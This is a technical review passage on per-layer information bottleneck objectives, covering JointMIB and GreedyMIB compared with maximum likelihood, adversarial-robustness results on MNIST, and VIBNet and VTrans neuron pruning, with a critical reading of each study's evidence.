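To measure how badly a pair fails, Charvin and colleagues use a quantity called unique information. In the order of a network, with the finer layer first, it is

$$UI = \min I(X;Z_2 \mid Z_1)$$

where the minimum is over all joint distributions that agree with the two optimal layers' own $p(x,z_1)$ and $p(x,z_2)$. It measures what the coarser layer must know about the input that the finer layer does not, and it is zero exactly when the pair fits into a chain. They divided it by $I(X;Z_1,Z_2)$, the information that both layers together hold about the input. The largest ratio over all pairs of trade-offs was typically about 1%. In six problems that they plotted it ranged from 0.31% to 2.03%, and it never exceeded 5.4% in any problem they tried, including some with 20 inputs and 10 labels.

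These figures suggest that conflicts between properly ordered layers are mild, but the evidence is weak. The distributions were small and random and lacked the structure of images, and the algorithm that finds the optimal layers can stop at a local optimum. Unique information also doesn't measure loss of relevance directly, and Charvin and colleagues know of no formula that converts one into the other. They noticed that unique information often drops sharply at values of $\beta$ where the finer layer gains an extra value, and suggest that a network's layers should be placed near such points. Their method can't locate these points for a large network because it needs the full table of input and label probabilities.

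Yang and colleagues also give an example in which the layers cannot all be optimal at the same time. The input consists of two independent parts, and the first layer's label is one part while the second layer's label is the other. An optimal first layer contains no information about the second part, so the second layer cannot extract anything about its label. The failure requires different labels at different layers, so the example does not count against the objectives of an ordinary classifier, which has the same label at every layer.

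### When each layer compresses the one before

The results so far measure every layer's compression against the input. Tishby and Zaslavsky's criterion and the bound that Nguyen and Choi train on measure it against the previous layer, using $I(Z_l;Z_{l-1})$. This changes which weights are compatible.

In the noisy-bit example, $Z_1$ differs from the label 14% of the time. If a fair bit differs from the label with probability $p$, a layer that compresses it becomes constant once $\beta$ reaches $(1-2p)^2$. This threshold is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for a layer that compresses the input, but only $0.72^2 = 0.518$ for one that compresses $Z_1$, so at $\beta_2 = 0.604$ the best second layer is constant. The same $Z_2$ as before, with 20% noise relative to the input, is still on the original information curve, but obtaining it requires lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.468.

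Kline and Palmer found an exact rule for the Gaussian case. If the first layer is optimal for the input at $\beta_1$, and the second is optimal for the first layer at $\beta_2$, then the second is also optimal for the input, at a weight $\beta$ given by

$$1 - \beta = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)$$

In the Gaussian example, weights of 0.5 and 0.25 combine to give 0.625. Kline and Palmer point out that where chained optima always remain optimal, one could train a network layer by layer on smaller problems. In principle, greedy training would then still reach an optimum, provided each layer had the right weight. The rule for combining weights does not hold for the noisy bits, where it would give 0.73 for weights of 0.493 and 0.468 instead of 0.604.

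For other distributions, a chain of this kind does fall short of the optimum. In a 2022 workshop paper, *Successive Refinement and Coarsening of the Information Bottleneck*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani simulated very long chains in which each layer slightly compressed the one before. On random problems with three inputs and three labels, the layers stayed fairly close to the optimal curve but fell visibly below it, with kinks where two values of a layer merged.

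Yousfi and Akyol, in *Successive Information Bottleneck and Applications in Deep Learning*, reported something more surprising. They wrote down a sum over $N$ layers,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[-I(Z_j;Y) + \beta_j\, I(Z_{j-1};Z_j)\Big], \qquad Z_0 = X$$

but left its exact solution for later work and optimised the layers greedily. No neural network was involved. They ran Tishby and colleagues' iterative equations on a known synthetic distribution with 64 inputs and two labels. They then compared a chain of two layers with five values each against a single layer with 25 values, a way of holding the number of connections fixed. At strong compression the two-layer chain had more relevance for the same information about the input, and at weak compression it had less. When every layer had 25 values, the two-layer chain did better.

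The advantage of two layers cannot be real, because the two steps combined are a random mapping from the input to at most 25 values, which the single layer could also have used. The reported advantage must come from the search, which can miss the best single layer, or from drawing the curves as the concave hull of the computed points. The shortfall at weak compression is real, because five values cannot carry as much information as 25. Yousfi and Akyol's experiment therefore gives no reason to expect a deeper chain to trade off compression and relevance better than one optimal layer.

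### Weighting the layers in a sum

Suppose first that the information terms are exact, each layer's compression is measured against the input, and training minimises the weighted sum $\sum_l \gamma_l \mathcal{L}_l$. If one chain puts every layer at its own optimum, that chain minimises the sum for any positive $\gamma_l$. The weights may affect how quickly training reaches the minimum, but no layer has to give up its own optimum to improve another.

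In Nguyen and Choi's experiments, all hidden layers have the same $\beta$. If $Z_1$ is optimal and every later layer copies it, all the layers have the same relevance and the same information about the input, so all are optimal, whatever the distribution of the data. The theorem's conflict therefore does not arise in this setting, even if it were genuine in others. A real network does need enough units and nearly noiseless connections to make the copies.

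The $\gamma_l$ matter if $\beta$ falls with depth. Swap the weights in the noisy-bit example, so that $\beta_1 = 0.604$ and $\beta_2 = 0.493$. The second layer's optimum now holds more about the input than the first's. The best compromise makes the two layers identical, and the sum then behaves like a single bottleneck with the average weight

$$\bar\beta = \frac{\gamma_1\beta_1 + \gamma_2\beta_2}{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2}$$

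With equal $\gamma_l$ this is 0.548, and both layers flip the input about 10% of the time. Raising $\gamma_2$ moves both flip rates towards 5%, the second layer's optimum. Keeping $\beta_l$ constant or increasing it with depth avoids this conflict. For data that are not refinable, some conflict would remain, and the $\gamma_l$ would determine which layers fall short of their optima.

*Goal-Oriented Ordered Autoencoding for Successive Refinement in Progressive Communication* (2026) instead uses a weighted sum of the prediction losses of successive prefixes, for codes that a receiver may cut short. Adding a single penalty on the information in the whole code turns this sum into an information-bottleneck objective. In a layered network, a single penalty on $I(Z_1;X)$ would also limit the information about $X$ in every later layer, by the data-processing inequality. But it would not favor further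 compression in later layers, so copying $Z_1$ would again be optimal.

JointMIB as trained does contain conflicts, but they come from its bounds, which penalise each layer for information about the previous layer. Copying the previous layer is then no longer optimal when all layers share the same $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.493$ at both layers of the noisy-bit example, and $Z_1$ fixed at its own optimum, the best $Z_2$ flips the input about 27% of the time. It keeps 0.16 bits about the input, whereas an exact copy of $Z_1$ would keep 0.714. Under the Gaussian rule, five layers trained in order at $\beta = 0.1$ end up as compressed as one bottleneck at $\beta = 0.41$. At the $\beta = 10^{-4}$ that Nguyen and Choi chose, four layers would be equivalent to one bottleneck at about $4 \times 10^{-4}$, so this effect is small in their networks.

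The relevance bounds can conflict too, because the layers share a decoder. In the earlier example with a varying output layer, the highest likelihood and the lowest loss for $Z_2$ required different output layers, so the ratio of $\gamma_0$ to $\gamma_2$ determines the result.

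## The Markov objective tested against maximum likelihood on the same network

Nguyen and Choi compared JointMIB and GreedyMIB with maximum likelihood on images and on a small problem where they could compute every information value exactly. The main baseline, stochastic maximum likelihood, uses the same network of random binary units but trains it only on the likelihood of its output.

### Exact information in a small network

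The small problem has 12 binary inputs, which make 4,096 equally likely patterns. Its binary label is balanced, so no layer can hold more than 1 bit of information about the label. The network has four hidden layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 units. Nguyen and Choi trained it from five random starting points per method, on 80% of the patterns, for up to 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They set $\beta = 10^{-4}$ and averaged the information values over the five runs.

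JointMIB matched the baseline's final relevance after 4.68% of the epochs, or about 940. GreedyMIB matched it after 17.95%, or about 3,600, while training only its first layer. The baseline's relevance never reached 0.8 bits, even when Nguyen and Choi extended its training to 100,000 epochs. An ideal decoder that sees one sample of a layer with 0.8 bits of relevance would guess the wrong label between 3% and 10% of the time.

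The 4.68% figure overstates JointMIB's speed because it is a share of all 20,000 epochs, and the baseline's relevance levelled off before training ended. JointMIB's loss also contains five cross-entropy terms in this network, which can act like a learning rate up to five times as large. The difference in final relevance is better evidence for JointMIB. The baseline stayed below 0.8 bits even after 100,000 epochs at the ordinary rate, which is roughly equivalent to 20,000 epochs at five times that rate.

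Compression cannot explain the higher relevance, because with 28 hidden units and $\beta = 10^{-4}$, the whole compression penalty is at most 0.0028 bits once the learned coins match the firing rates. The relevance terms are the likelier cause. They favour less random layers, and one sample of a less random layer gives more information about the label.

The baseline can have lower relevance than JointMIB and still predict as well, because maximum likelihood averages over many samples, as in the earlier example with a varying output layer. In the information plane, JointMIB scores higher on relevance, which its loss is designed to increase.

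JointMIB's relevance rose to a peak and then fell. Nguyen and Choi attribute the fall to the mismatch between the exact objective and its bounds, because past some point training can lower the bound while the true relevance gets worse. They add that $I(Z_l;X)$ must then fall to compensate. At this $\beta$ it cannot fall far enough, because offsetting a loss of 0.1 bits of relevance would take a fall of 1,000 bits in $I(Z_l;X)$, and the widest layer holds at most 10 bits. The exact objective therefore got worse during this phase.

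A mismatch in the relevance bound could still be responsible, since a better decoder can lower the loss while the layer loses information. Overfitting could also be responsible if the exact values cover all 4,096 patterns, because training used only 80% of them. In their preprint, Nguyen and Choi report that the baseline's relevance also declined during the 100,000-epoch run, which favours a cause that both methods share, such as overfitting.

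### Handwritten digits and small photographs

For MNIST, Nguyen and Choi used two hidden layers of 512 units. They chose the settings on 10,000 held-out training images, retrained on the full training set, and averaged the test results over the same five initialisations for every method. The stochastic networks drew 32 samples per random layer. VIB used the deterministic network as its encoder, with one random layer added. The preprint also has results for CIFAR-10, which the 2019 paper leaves out:

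| Training | MNIST error | Errors on 10,000 digits | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 1.73% | 173 | 53.91% |
| VIB | 1.45% | 145 | 54.41% |
| Stochastic maximum likelihood | 1.44% | 144 | 55.94% |
| GreedyMIB | 1.54% | 154 | 57.61% |
| JointMIB | 1.36% | 136 | 55.62% |

JointMIB made 37 fewer errors than the deterministic network on MNIST, but stochastic maximum likelihood accounts for 29 of them, which leaves at most eight for the per-layer objective. Those eight images are a difference of 0.08 points. For a single network with an error rate near 1.4%, the chance selection of 10,000 test images gives a larger standard error, about 0.12 points. Testing both methods on the same images and averaging five runs make the comparison more precise than that. But the table doesn't report the spread between runs, so readers can't tell whether eight images is more than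 the usual variation between initialisations.

The deterministic baseline also looks weak. Raiko and colleagues got 1.51% error from a deterministic network with layers of only 200 units, and Alemi and colleagues got 1.38% from one with 1,024, which is within two images of JointMIB. These networks differ in more than width, so their results do not replace a comparison on the same architecture, but they suggest that tuning an ordinary network better could help as much as changing the objective.

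On CIFAR-10 the ranking of the two schemes reverses. GreedyMIB beats maximum likelihood by 1.67 points, or 167 images, and JointMIB falls 0.32 points below it. The standard error at this accuracy is about half a point, so JointMIB and maximum likelihood are effectively tied, but GreedyMIB's lead is large enough to take seriously. All five accuracies are low for this dataset because fully connected layers are poorly suited to photographs.

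In 2019 Nguyen and Choi attributed GreedyMIB's poor result on MNIST to conflict between layers and to the difficulty of deciding when to stop training each one. Both explanations should apply just as much to CIFAR-10, where GreedyMIB came first. Each scheme did better on one dataset, so the results do not show that joint training is better than greedy training.

### Completing half a digit

The third comparison uses Raiko and colleagues' task of predicting the lower half of a digit from the upper half. Nguyen and Choi trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units by plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate of 0.01. They left out GreedyMIB because it requires too much computation. They compared samples from JointMIB after 60 epochs with samples from maximum likelihood after 200.

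They judged the samples by eye. Every JointMIB digit was recognisable, while some of the baseline's 2s, 4s, 5s and 7s were distorted. The baseline's samples from earlier epochs looked no better to them.

JointMIB's loss contains three cross-entropy terms here, so 60 epochs may correspond to as many as 180 at the baseline's effective learning rate, which would remove most of the apparent saving in training time. The difference in quality may be real, but producing recognisable samples is only part of the task. A network that always drew the same neat completion would produce recognisable samples but miss the other possible completions. The negative log-likelihood on test images, which Raiko and colleagues reported, would penalise that failure, but Nguyen and Choi do not report it.

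### Extra loss terms or compression

JointMIB adds both a relevance term for each hidden layer and compression. The results table doesn't include the two networks that would separate their effects, one with the relevance terms and $\beta = 0$, and one with maximum likelihood plus the compression terms.

The search for $\beta$ comes close to testing the objective without compression. Nguyen and Choi tried ten values, from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-10}$. At the smallest, the compression penalty for all 1,024 hidden units is at most about $10^{-7}$ bits, so only the relevance terms have any effect. They report that $10^{-4}$ worked best on the validation images and that values too far in either direction could hurt generalisation. This suggests that compression contributed something to the MNIST result. However, they present the search as learning curves and give a test error only for the chosen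 value, so it is impossible to say how much of the eight-image improvement came from compression.

The search also gives JointMIB some advantage, because it allowed ten attempts to find a good amount of regularisation, while the maximum-likelihood baseline had no explicit regulariser to tune. Comparing against a baseline with tuned weight decay, which penalises large weights, would have been fairer.

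### The cost of sampling

With 32 samples per layer, the sampling tree for the MNIST network has 1,024 end points for every image. Even so, Nguyen and Choi say their estimates of the information terms have high variance. They suggest limiting the computation by making only some layers random.

All the stochastic networks in the MNIST test used 32 samples per layer, so JointMIB and maximum likelihood were compared at the same sample count. But separate passes from input to output are enough for maximum likelihood and not enough for JointMIB, and a deterministic network needs only a single pass. Epoch counts don't reflect these differences, and Nguyen and Choi report no training times, so their claim of faster learning is about the number of epochs, not the amount of computation.

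### Attacks on a network with random layers

Nguyen and Choi also attacked the networks with small changes to the first 1,000 MNIST test images. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular one, and they tried all nine wrong labels for each image. The figures are the accuracy that remained:

| Training | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
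| Deterministic network | 0% | 0% |
| VIB | 83.70% | 93.10% |
| Stochastic maximum likelihood | 83.00% | 95.20% |
| GreedyMIB | 83.21% | 94.30% |
| JointMIB | 84.16% | 96.00% |

Almost all of the difference from the deterministic network comes from adding random units, whichever objective is used. JointMIB leads stochastic maximum likelihood by a further eight images in the untargeted test. Compression does not seem to explain this lead, because Nguyen and Choi found that values of $\beta$ below $10^{-4}$ gave comparable robustness and that large values reduced robustness.

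The absolute figures are hard to believe, because Nguyen and Choi state no limit on the size of the attack, yet their random networks kept more than 80% accuracy. The attack, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change to an input that fools the network, and its standard form doesn't limit the size of that change. An attacker with no limit should always succeed, and a check of this kind exposed the weak attacks on VIB. *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness* (2019) confirms that unlimited attacks succeed every time against its networks, and *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) requires accuracy to fall to zero or to chance under such attacks.

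The two columns are also inconsistent with a thorough untargeted attack. JointMIB gave a wrong label after 15.84% of the targeted attempts, so at least 15.84% of the images had a change that fooled it. An untargeted attacker could reuse those changes, which would reduce accuracy to 84.16% or less. The untargeted attack left accuracy at 96%, so in every 100 images it missed at least 12 that the targeted attack had shown to be vulnerable. Nguyen and Choi expected accuracy to be higher under the untargeted attack because they considered targeted attacks harder to resist, but a thorough search would reverse that order.

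Randomness is a likely explanation. The attack stops at the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, which leaves the image just across the boundary between two labels. A new draw of the noise can then put it back on the correct side. Untargeted changes can be smaller than targeted ones, so they would fail this way more often, which fits the pattern in the table. Binary units also make the attack harder, because the attacker has to approximate the gradient through every sampled 0 or 1.

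The standard remedy is to attack using the gradient averaged over many draws of the noise, a method called expectation over transformation. Nguyen and Choi do not mention doing this. Averaging can reverse a result, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) found with Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds noise inside the network. The defence improved accuracy under ordinary attacks and passed the five usual checks for attacks that fail because of misleading gradients. When the attacker averaged over the noise, networks with the defence did worse than networks without it.

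That result also weakens the case for the causal version of VIB, whose evidence is a similar list of checks. JointMIB's eight-image lead over maximum likelihood is far smaller than the uncertainty about the attack, so the robustness figures give no good reason to prefer the per-layer objective.

### Larger networks and later work

Nguyen and Choi left larger networks and datasets to future work, and no one appears to have repeated their comparison at scale. The closest test, *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* by Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), trains deterministic layers one at a time. They attach a small temporary classifier to each layer or block and minimise its cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times an estimate of the layer's entropy, which serves as the compression term. They estimate the entropy from the similarities between examples in a batch.

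They also report an older method, Greedy LS, which uses the temporary classifiers without the entropy penalty. This provides the kind of separation that the JointMIB results lack. VGG and ResNet are standard convolutional networks, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

| Network and data | Whole network, cross-entropy | Layer by layer, cross-entropy | Layer by layer, with compression |
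|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.37% | 89.37% | 90.22% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.64% | 89.59% | 92.21% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.02% | 90.40% | 91.73% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 68.64% | 65.42% | 67.63% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.93% | 67.92% | 69.75% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.61% | 69.72% | 72.03% |

Compression raised the accuracy of layer-by-layer training in all six cases, by between 0.85 and 2.62 points. These gains are much larger than JointMIB's on MNIST, although this table also lacks a measure of spread. Ordinary training of the whole network was still more accurate in every case, by up to 3.58 points, so the compression penalty recovered only part of what separate training had lost. These results don't show whether the penalty would also help a network trained as a whole, as JointMIB is.

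The layer-by-layer method beat ordinary training on traffic signs. On the Chinese signs it scored 98.73% against 98.23%, a difference of about six images in a test set of some 1,230, and compression accounted for only one or two of those six. On the German signs it scored 97.88% against 97.38%, a difference of about 63 images out of 12,630. Without the compression penalty, it scored 97.32% on the German signs, so the whole gain there depended on the penalty.

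*Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) trains an eight-layer network with cross-entropy and one compression term, on the final representation. The earlier layers have no terms of their own, so the method is closer to VIB than to JointMIB. It improves robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With four time steps per image, that accuracy fell from 92.94% to 89.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.80% to 64.73% on CIFAR-100.

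One of its baselines, NBP-SNN, computes a bottleneck loss at each layer and trains without backpropagation. On noisy inputs, it was more accurate than plain cross-entropy training in 12 of 18 conditions and less accurate in six. The largest gain was 1.9 points. NBP-SNN changes both the loss and the training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the per-layer loss terms.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models*, measure a per-layer objective but do not train on it. They adapt a pretrained vision transformer to new tasks by freezing its weights and learning a few extra vectors, called prompts, for each layer. A search picks one of four ways for each layer to combine its prompts with the image features. The training loss adds two terms to the task loss, one to keep the search exploring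 and one to favour operations that need less computation, but it contains no information terms.

After training, Xiao and colleagues estimated $I(Z_l;X) - I(Z_l;Y)$ for each layer on the CUB bird photographs and found lower values than for ordinary prompt tuning. This is the bottleneck objective at $\beta = 1$, where a layer that ignores its input is optimal. A lower value can therefore come from discarding information of any kind, although their separate estimates show higher relevance in the deeper layers. They describe the measurements as evidence of a better trade-off, not as proof of what caused the accuracy gains.

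## Per-layer compression used to remove neurons: VIBNet

The tests of JointMIB do not separate the effect of compression from that of the extra relevance terms. VIBNet, the method of Dai and colleagues, comes closer to separating them because all its relevance terms reduce to one cross-entropy at the output. Unlike JointMIB, VIBNet uses the compression penalty to find neurons that a network can do without, so that removing them reduces the memory and computation the network needs.

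They start from Tishby and Zaslavsky's criterion for each layer, $\beta_l\, I(Z_l;Z_{l-1}) - I(Z_l;Y)$, and add it up over the hidden layers. (Their symbol for the compression weight is $\gamma_i$, which would clash with the layer weights in JointMIB.)

### The penalty on one neuron

Let $f$ be the ordinary output of a neuron, after the weighted sum, batch normalisation and nonlinearity. VIBNet multiplies it by a random number:

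$$z = (\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\, f, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Each neuron has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which training adjusts along with the weights. Both are the same for every input, unlike the noise level in VIB. If $f = 2$, the output of a neuron with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2, while the output of a neuron with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$ has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 2.

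Given the previous layer, $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu f$ and variance $\sigma^2 f^2$. The usual upper bound on the compression term needs a chosen marginal, and Dai and colleagues use a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\xi$. The average divergence is then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{(\mu^2+\sigma^2) f^2}{\xi} - \log\frac{\sigma^2 f^2}{\xi} - 1\Big]$$

Alemi and colleagues fixed their marginal in advance. Here one can solve for the best variance by setting the derivative with respect to $\xi$ to zero, which gives $\xi = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, the neuron's mean squared output. With this value the first term averages 1 and cancels the −1, leaving

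$$\tfrac12\Big[\log\Big(1+\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\Big) + \psi\Big], \qquad \psi = \log \mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[\log f^2]$$

Dai and colleagues drop $\psi$ and absorb the factor ½ into $\beta_l$, so the penalty on a neuron is $\log(1+\mu^2/\sigma^2)$. For the neuron with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty is $\log 101 = 4.62$ nats, and for the one with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, it is $\log 1.01 = 0.01$ nats. After training, they keep neurons like the first and delete those like the second.

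The formula has the same form as the classical limit on how much information a noisy channel can carry, which grows with $\log(1 + \text{signal power}/\text{noise power})$. Rao, Jiang and Moyer (2024), in *Training Noise Token Pruning*, apply that limit to a network with additive noise, where a layer could pass more information by making its signal larger. They rely on the network's normalisation layers to prevent this. In VIBNet, a larger $f$ raises the signal and the noise together, so the penalty stays the same.

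### Why it removes some neurons and spares others

Each neuron's penalty is $\log(1+\alpha)$, where $\alpha = \mu^2/\sigma^2$. The slope of this penalty, $1/(1+\alpha)$, is 0.99 for a noisy neuron with $\alpha = 0.01$ and 0.0099 for a precise one with $\alpha = 100$, so the same small reduction in $\alpha$ lowers the penalty a hundred times as much for the noisy neuron. The total penalty is also lower when the signal is concentrated in fewer neurons. Two neurons with $\alpha = 50$ each have a total penalty of 7.86 nats, while one with $\alpha = 100$ and one with $\alpha = 0$ have a total of 4.62.

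The usual alternative is an $\ell_1$ penalty, $\lambda|\mu|$, which has the same slope everywhere. To compare the two, hold the rest of the network constant and suppose that the prediction loss is $a(z-m)^2$, where $z$ now stands for the neuron's random multiplier and $m$ is its best value. Dai and colleagues analyse quadratic approximations of this kind. Minimising over $\sigma$ and then $\mu$ gives

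$$\mu = m - \frac{\beta}{a\,m} \quad\text{if } m > \sqrt{\beta/a}, \qquad \mu = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

whereas the $\ell_1$ penalty gives $\mu = m - \lambda/(2a)$, or zero if that is negative. With $\beta/a = 0.01$ and $\lambda$ set so that both methods cut off at 0.1:

| Best multiplier $m$ | $\mu$ with $\ell_1$ penalty | $\mu$ with VIBNet penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
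| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Both penalties set the weakest neuron to zero. The $\ell_1$ penalty also shrinks every remaining neuron by the same 0.1, so removing more neurons weakens the useful ones further, whereas VIBNet shrinks the most important neurons least.

Rescaling also affects the two penalties differently. Halving a neuron's $\mu$ and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the neuron's $\ell_1$ penalty. In VIBNet, the predictions stay unchanged only if $\sigma$ is halved too, so the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ and the penalty stay the same.

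The shape of the VIBNet penalty depends on $a$, which measures how sharply the prediction loss curves. At $\beta/a = 0.01$, the pull towards zero is ten times as strong on a multiplier near 0 as on a multiplier of 1, so the penalty behaves almost like a count of the surviving neurons. At $\beta/a = 100$, the two pulls differ by only 5%, so the penalty is nearly an $\ell_1$ penalty. Dai and colleagues consider this change of shape an advantage, because a penalty that counts neurons has many poor local minima, and the milder form applies where the prediction loss is too flat to help much in choosing which neurons to keep. Their argument concerns quadratic approximations with the weights held fixed, so it doesn't guarantee the same advantage for a whole network.

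### The loss beside maximum likelihood

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{VIBNet} = -L\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid z_L)\big] + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\beta_l\sum_{j}\log\Big(1+\frac{\mu_{l,j}^2}{\sigma_{l,j}^2}\Big)$$

where $q(y \mid z_L)$ is the output layer's prediction and the inner sum runs over the neurons of layer $l$, or over the filters if the layer is convolutional.

Setting every $\mu$ to 1 and every $\sigma$ to 0 turns the model into an ordinary network, and the first term becomes $L$ times the maximum-likelihood loss. But this makes the penalty infinite, so the ordinary network cannot be the minimum if any $\beta_l$ is positive. Maximum likelihood is the special case in which every $\beta_l$ is zero and there is no noise.

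The factor $L$ appears because the sum contains one relevance term per layer, and Dai and colleagues replace each with the same cross-entropy. They value it because it automatically keeps the penalties of a deep network from outweighing the cross-entropy. But like the repeated cross-entropy terms in JointMIB, the factor in effect rescales $\beta$, which has to be tuned anyway. It mainly makes a given value of $\beta$ comparable between networks of different depths.

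### Departures from the bottleneck theory

Dai and colleagues begin with the same relevance decoder for each layer as Nguyen and Choi, but apply Jensen's inequality once more, so that every layer's relevance bound becomes the loss of the deepest layer. Training then takes little computation, because no sampling tree is necessary. But the hidden layers no longer have their own relevance terms, so VIBNet adds only noise and compression to maximum likelihood.

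Dropping $\psi$ has a larger effect on the theory, because the remaining loss is no longer an upper bound on the information-bottleneck objective. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that $\psi$ can be arbitrarily large if $f$ is close to zero for a substantial share of inputs. The common ReLU nonlinearity outputs exactly zero for every negative input, which makes $\psi$ infinite. Suppose that $f$ is 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the rest, and that $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. The penalty is zero, but the neuron still transmits one bit, since its output is exactly 0 in the first case and a random non-zero number in the second.

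The network used at test time also differs from the trained one, because Dai and colleagues replace each random multiplier with its mean $\mu$ to avoid the extra computation of sampling. The neuron in the last example would then always output 0, and the bit would be lost. They say that the noise and the bottleneck serve only to produce a useful loss for compressing what is in effect a deterministic network.

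### A justification that does not need the bound

Because of these approximations, Dai and colleagues treat the information bottleneck as "loose inspiration" and defend the loss separately, with three propositions.

The first result is that at any minimum of the loss, a neuron that carries no information about the previous layer has $\alpha = 0$. For such a neuron, $f$ must be constant, so one can move its average contribution into the next layer's bias and set $\mu$ to zero, which lowers the penalty without changing the predictions. Conversely, $\alpha = 0$ guarantees only that the neuron's information is at most $\psi$. It guarantees zero information if more noise in that neuron always worsens the predictions near the minimum, because training would then also reduce $\sigma$ to zero.

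According to the second proposition, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero also has $\alpha = 0$ at a minimum. Its signal and noise cannot affect the predictions, so $\alpha$ affects only the penalty.

The third uses the quadratic approximation, with the curvature written as $A^\top A$ for some matrix $A$. At any local minimum of the approximate loss, the number of neurons with non-zero $\mu$ is at most one more than the rank of $A$. This limit is useful only if the rank is well below the number of neurons. Dai and colleagues expect this in oversized networks, where many changes to the neurons leave the loss almost unchanged.

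These results support the rule of deleting neurons with small $\alpha$, but they are weaker evidence for this particular penalty, because the first two propositions' arguments about useless neurons would work equally well for an $\ell_1$ penalty on $\mu$. The results also don't show that VIBNet removes only neurons that were useless to begin with. With a large enough $\beta$, training can suppress a useful neuron until it carries no information and meets the rule for deletion.

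### Results in 2018

Dai and colleagues tested VIBNet on the standard pruning benchmarks of the time. LeNet-300-100 is a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network, and VGG-16 is a much larger one. They chose $\beta$ to roughly match the best accuracy that earlier methods had reported and then compared sizes. The table sets VIBNet against one strong rival in each setting:

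| Network and data | Rival | Weights kept, rival | Weights kept, VIBNet | Error, rival | Error, VIBNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | L0-sep | 10.01% | 3.59% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | BC-GHS | 0.64% | 0.83% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | BC-GHS | 5.40% | 5.30% | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SBPa | 5.78% | 5.45% | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Network Slimming | 11.50% | 5.79% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
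| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Network Slimming | 24.90% | 15.08% | 26.5% | 25.9% |

L0-sep penalises a smoothed count of the active weights, BC-GHS and SBPa are Bayesian methods, and Network Slimming uses an $\ell_1$-type penalty. VIBNet's results on CIFAR-10 vary because Dai and colleagues used the same version of the network and the same training data as each method they compared it with.

In LeNet-300-100, VIBNet kept 97 of the 784 input pixels, 71 of the 300 units in the first hidden layer and 33 of the 100 in the second, which leaves 9,560 of 266,200 weights. Another method, L0, had a lower error (1.4%) but kept 26% of the weights. On LeNet-5, BC-GHS kept fewer weights than VIBNet but needed 153,000 multiplications per image, compared with VIBNet's 94,000.

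The comparison with Network Slimming is the most informative about the penalty itself. At the same 6.2% error, VIBNet kept half as many weights and needed 116 million multiplications instead of 195.5 million. After a later round of pruning and retraining, Network Slimming kept 8.60% of the weights and had 5.9% error. VIBNet reached 5.8% error after retraining its pruned network once. These results agree with the argument against $\ell_1$ penalties, though the methods differ in other ways and the tables report no variation between runs.

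The tables show that VIBNet pruned better than competing methods, but they don't show whether per-layer compression raised or lowered accuracy, because none of them includes the unpruned network trained by maximum likelihood.

Dai and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the input and the first hidden layer of LeNet-300-100 during training. In VIBNet, the estimate rose for the first several epochs and then fell as pruning began. The penalty should cause this fall. In an ordinary network, the estimate kept rising, but this is harder to interpret because, as they note, the true mutual information of a deterministic network is infinite.

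### From neurons to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more kinds of parts to remove. Their attention layers contain several heads, which move information between the words of a text, and feed-forward layers then process each word separately. *VTrans* (Dutta, Gupta and Agarwal, 2024) applies VIBNet's random multipliers and its $\log(1+\mu^2/\sigma^2)$ penalty to the heads, the feed-forward units, the word embeddings and whole layers. Its loss omits the factor $L$ and adds a term that pushes the network toward a chosen size, so $\beta$ no longer determines how much is pruned, and the penalty mainly influences which parts are removed. *VTrans* also uses distillation, which trains the pruned network to imitate the original.

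VTrans cut the language model BERT from 109 million parameters to 28 million, and its average score on eight language tasks fell from 84.8 to 81.0. CoFi, an earlier pruning method, scored 76.7 at the same size. Part of this lead comes from components other than the bottleneck. Without distillation, VTrans scored 0.8 to 4.1 points lower on the three tasks Dutta and colleagues checked, and leaving the embeddings unpruned lowered scores by 0.4 to 2.7 points. They did not run the same procedure with a different penalty, which would show what the bottleneck contributes.

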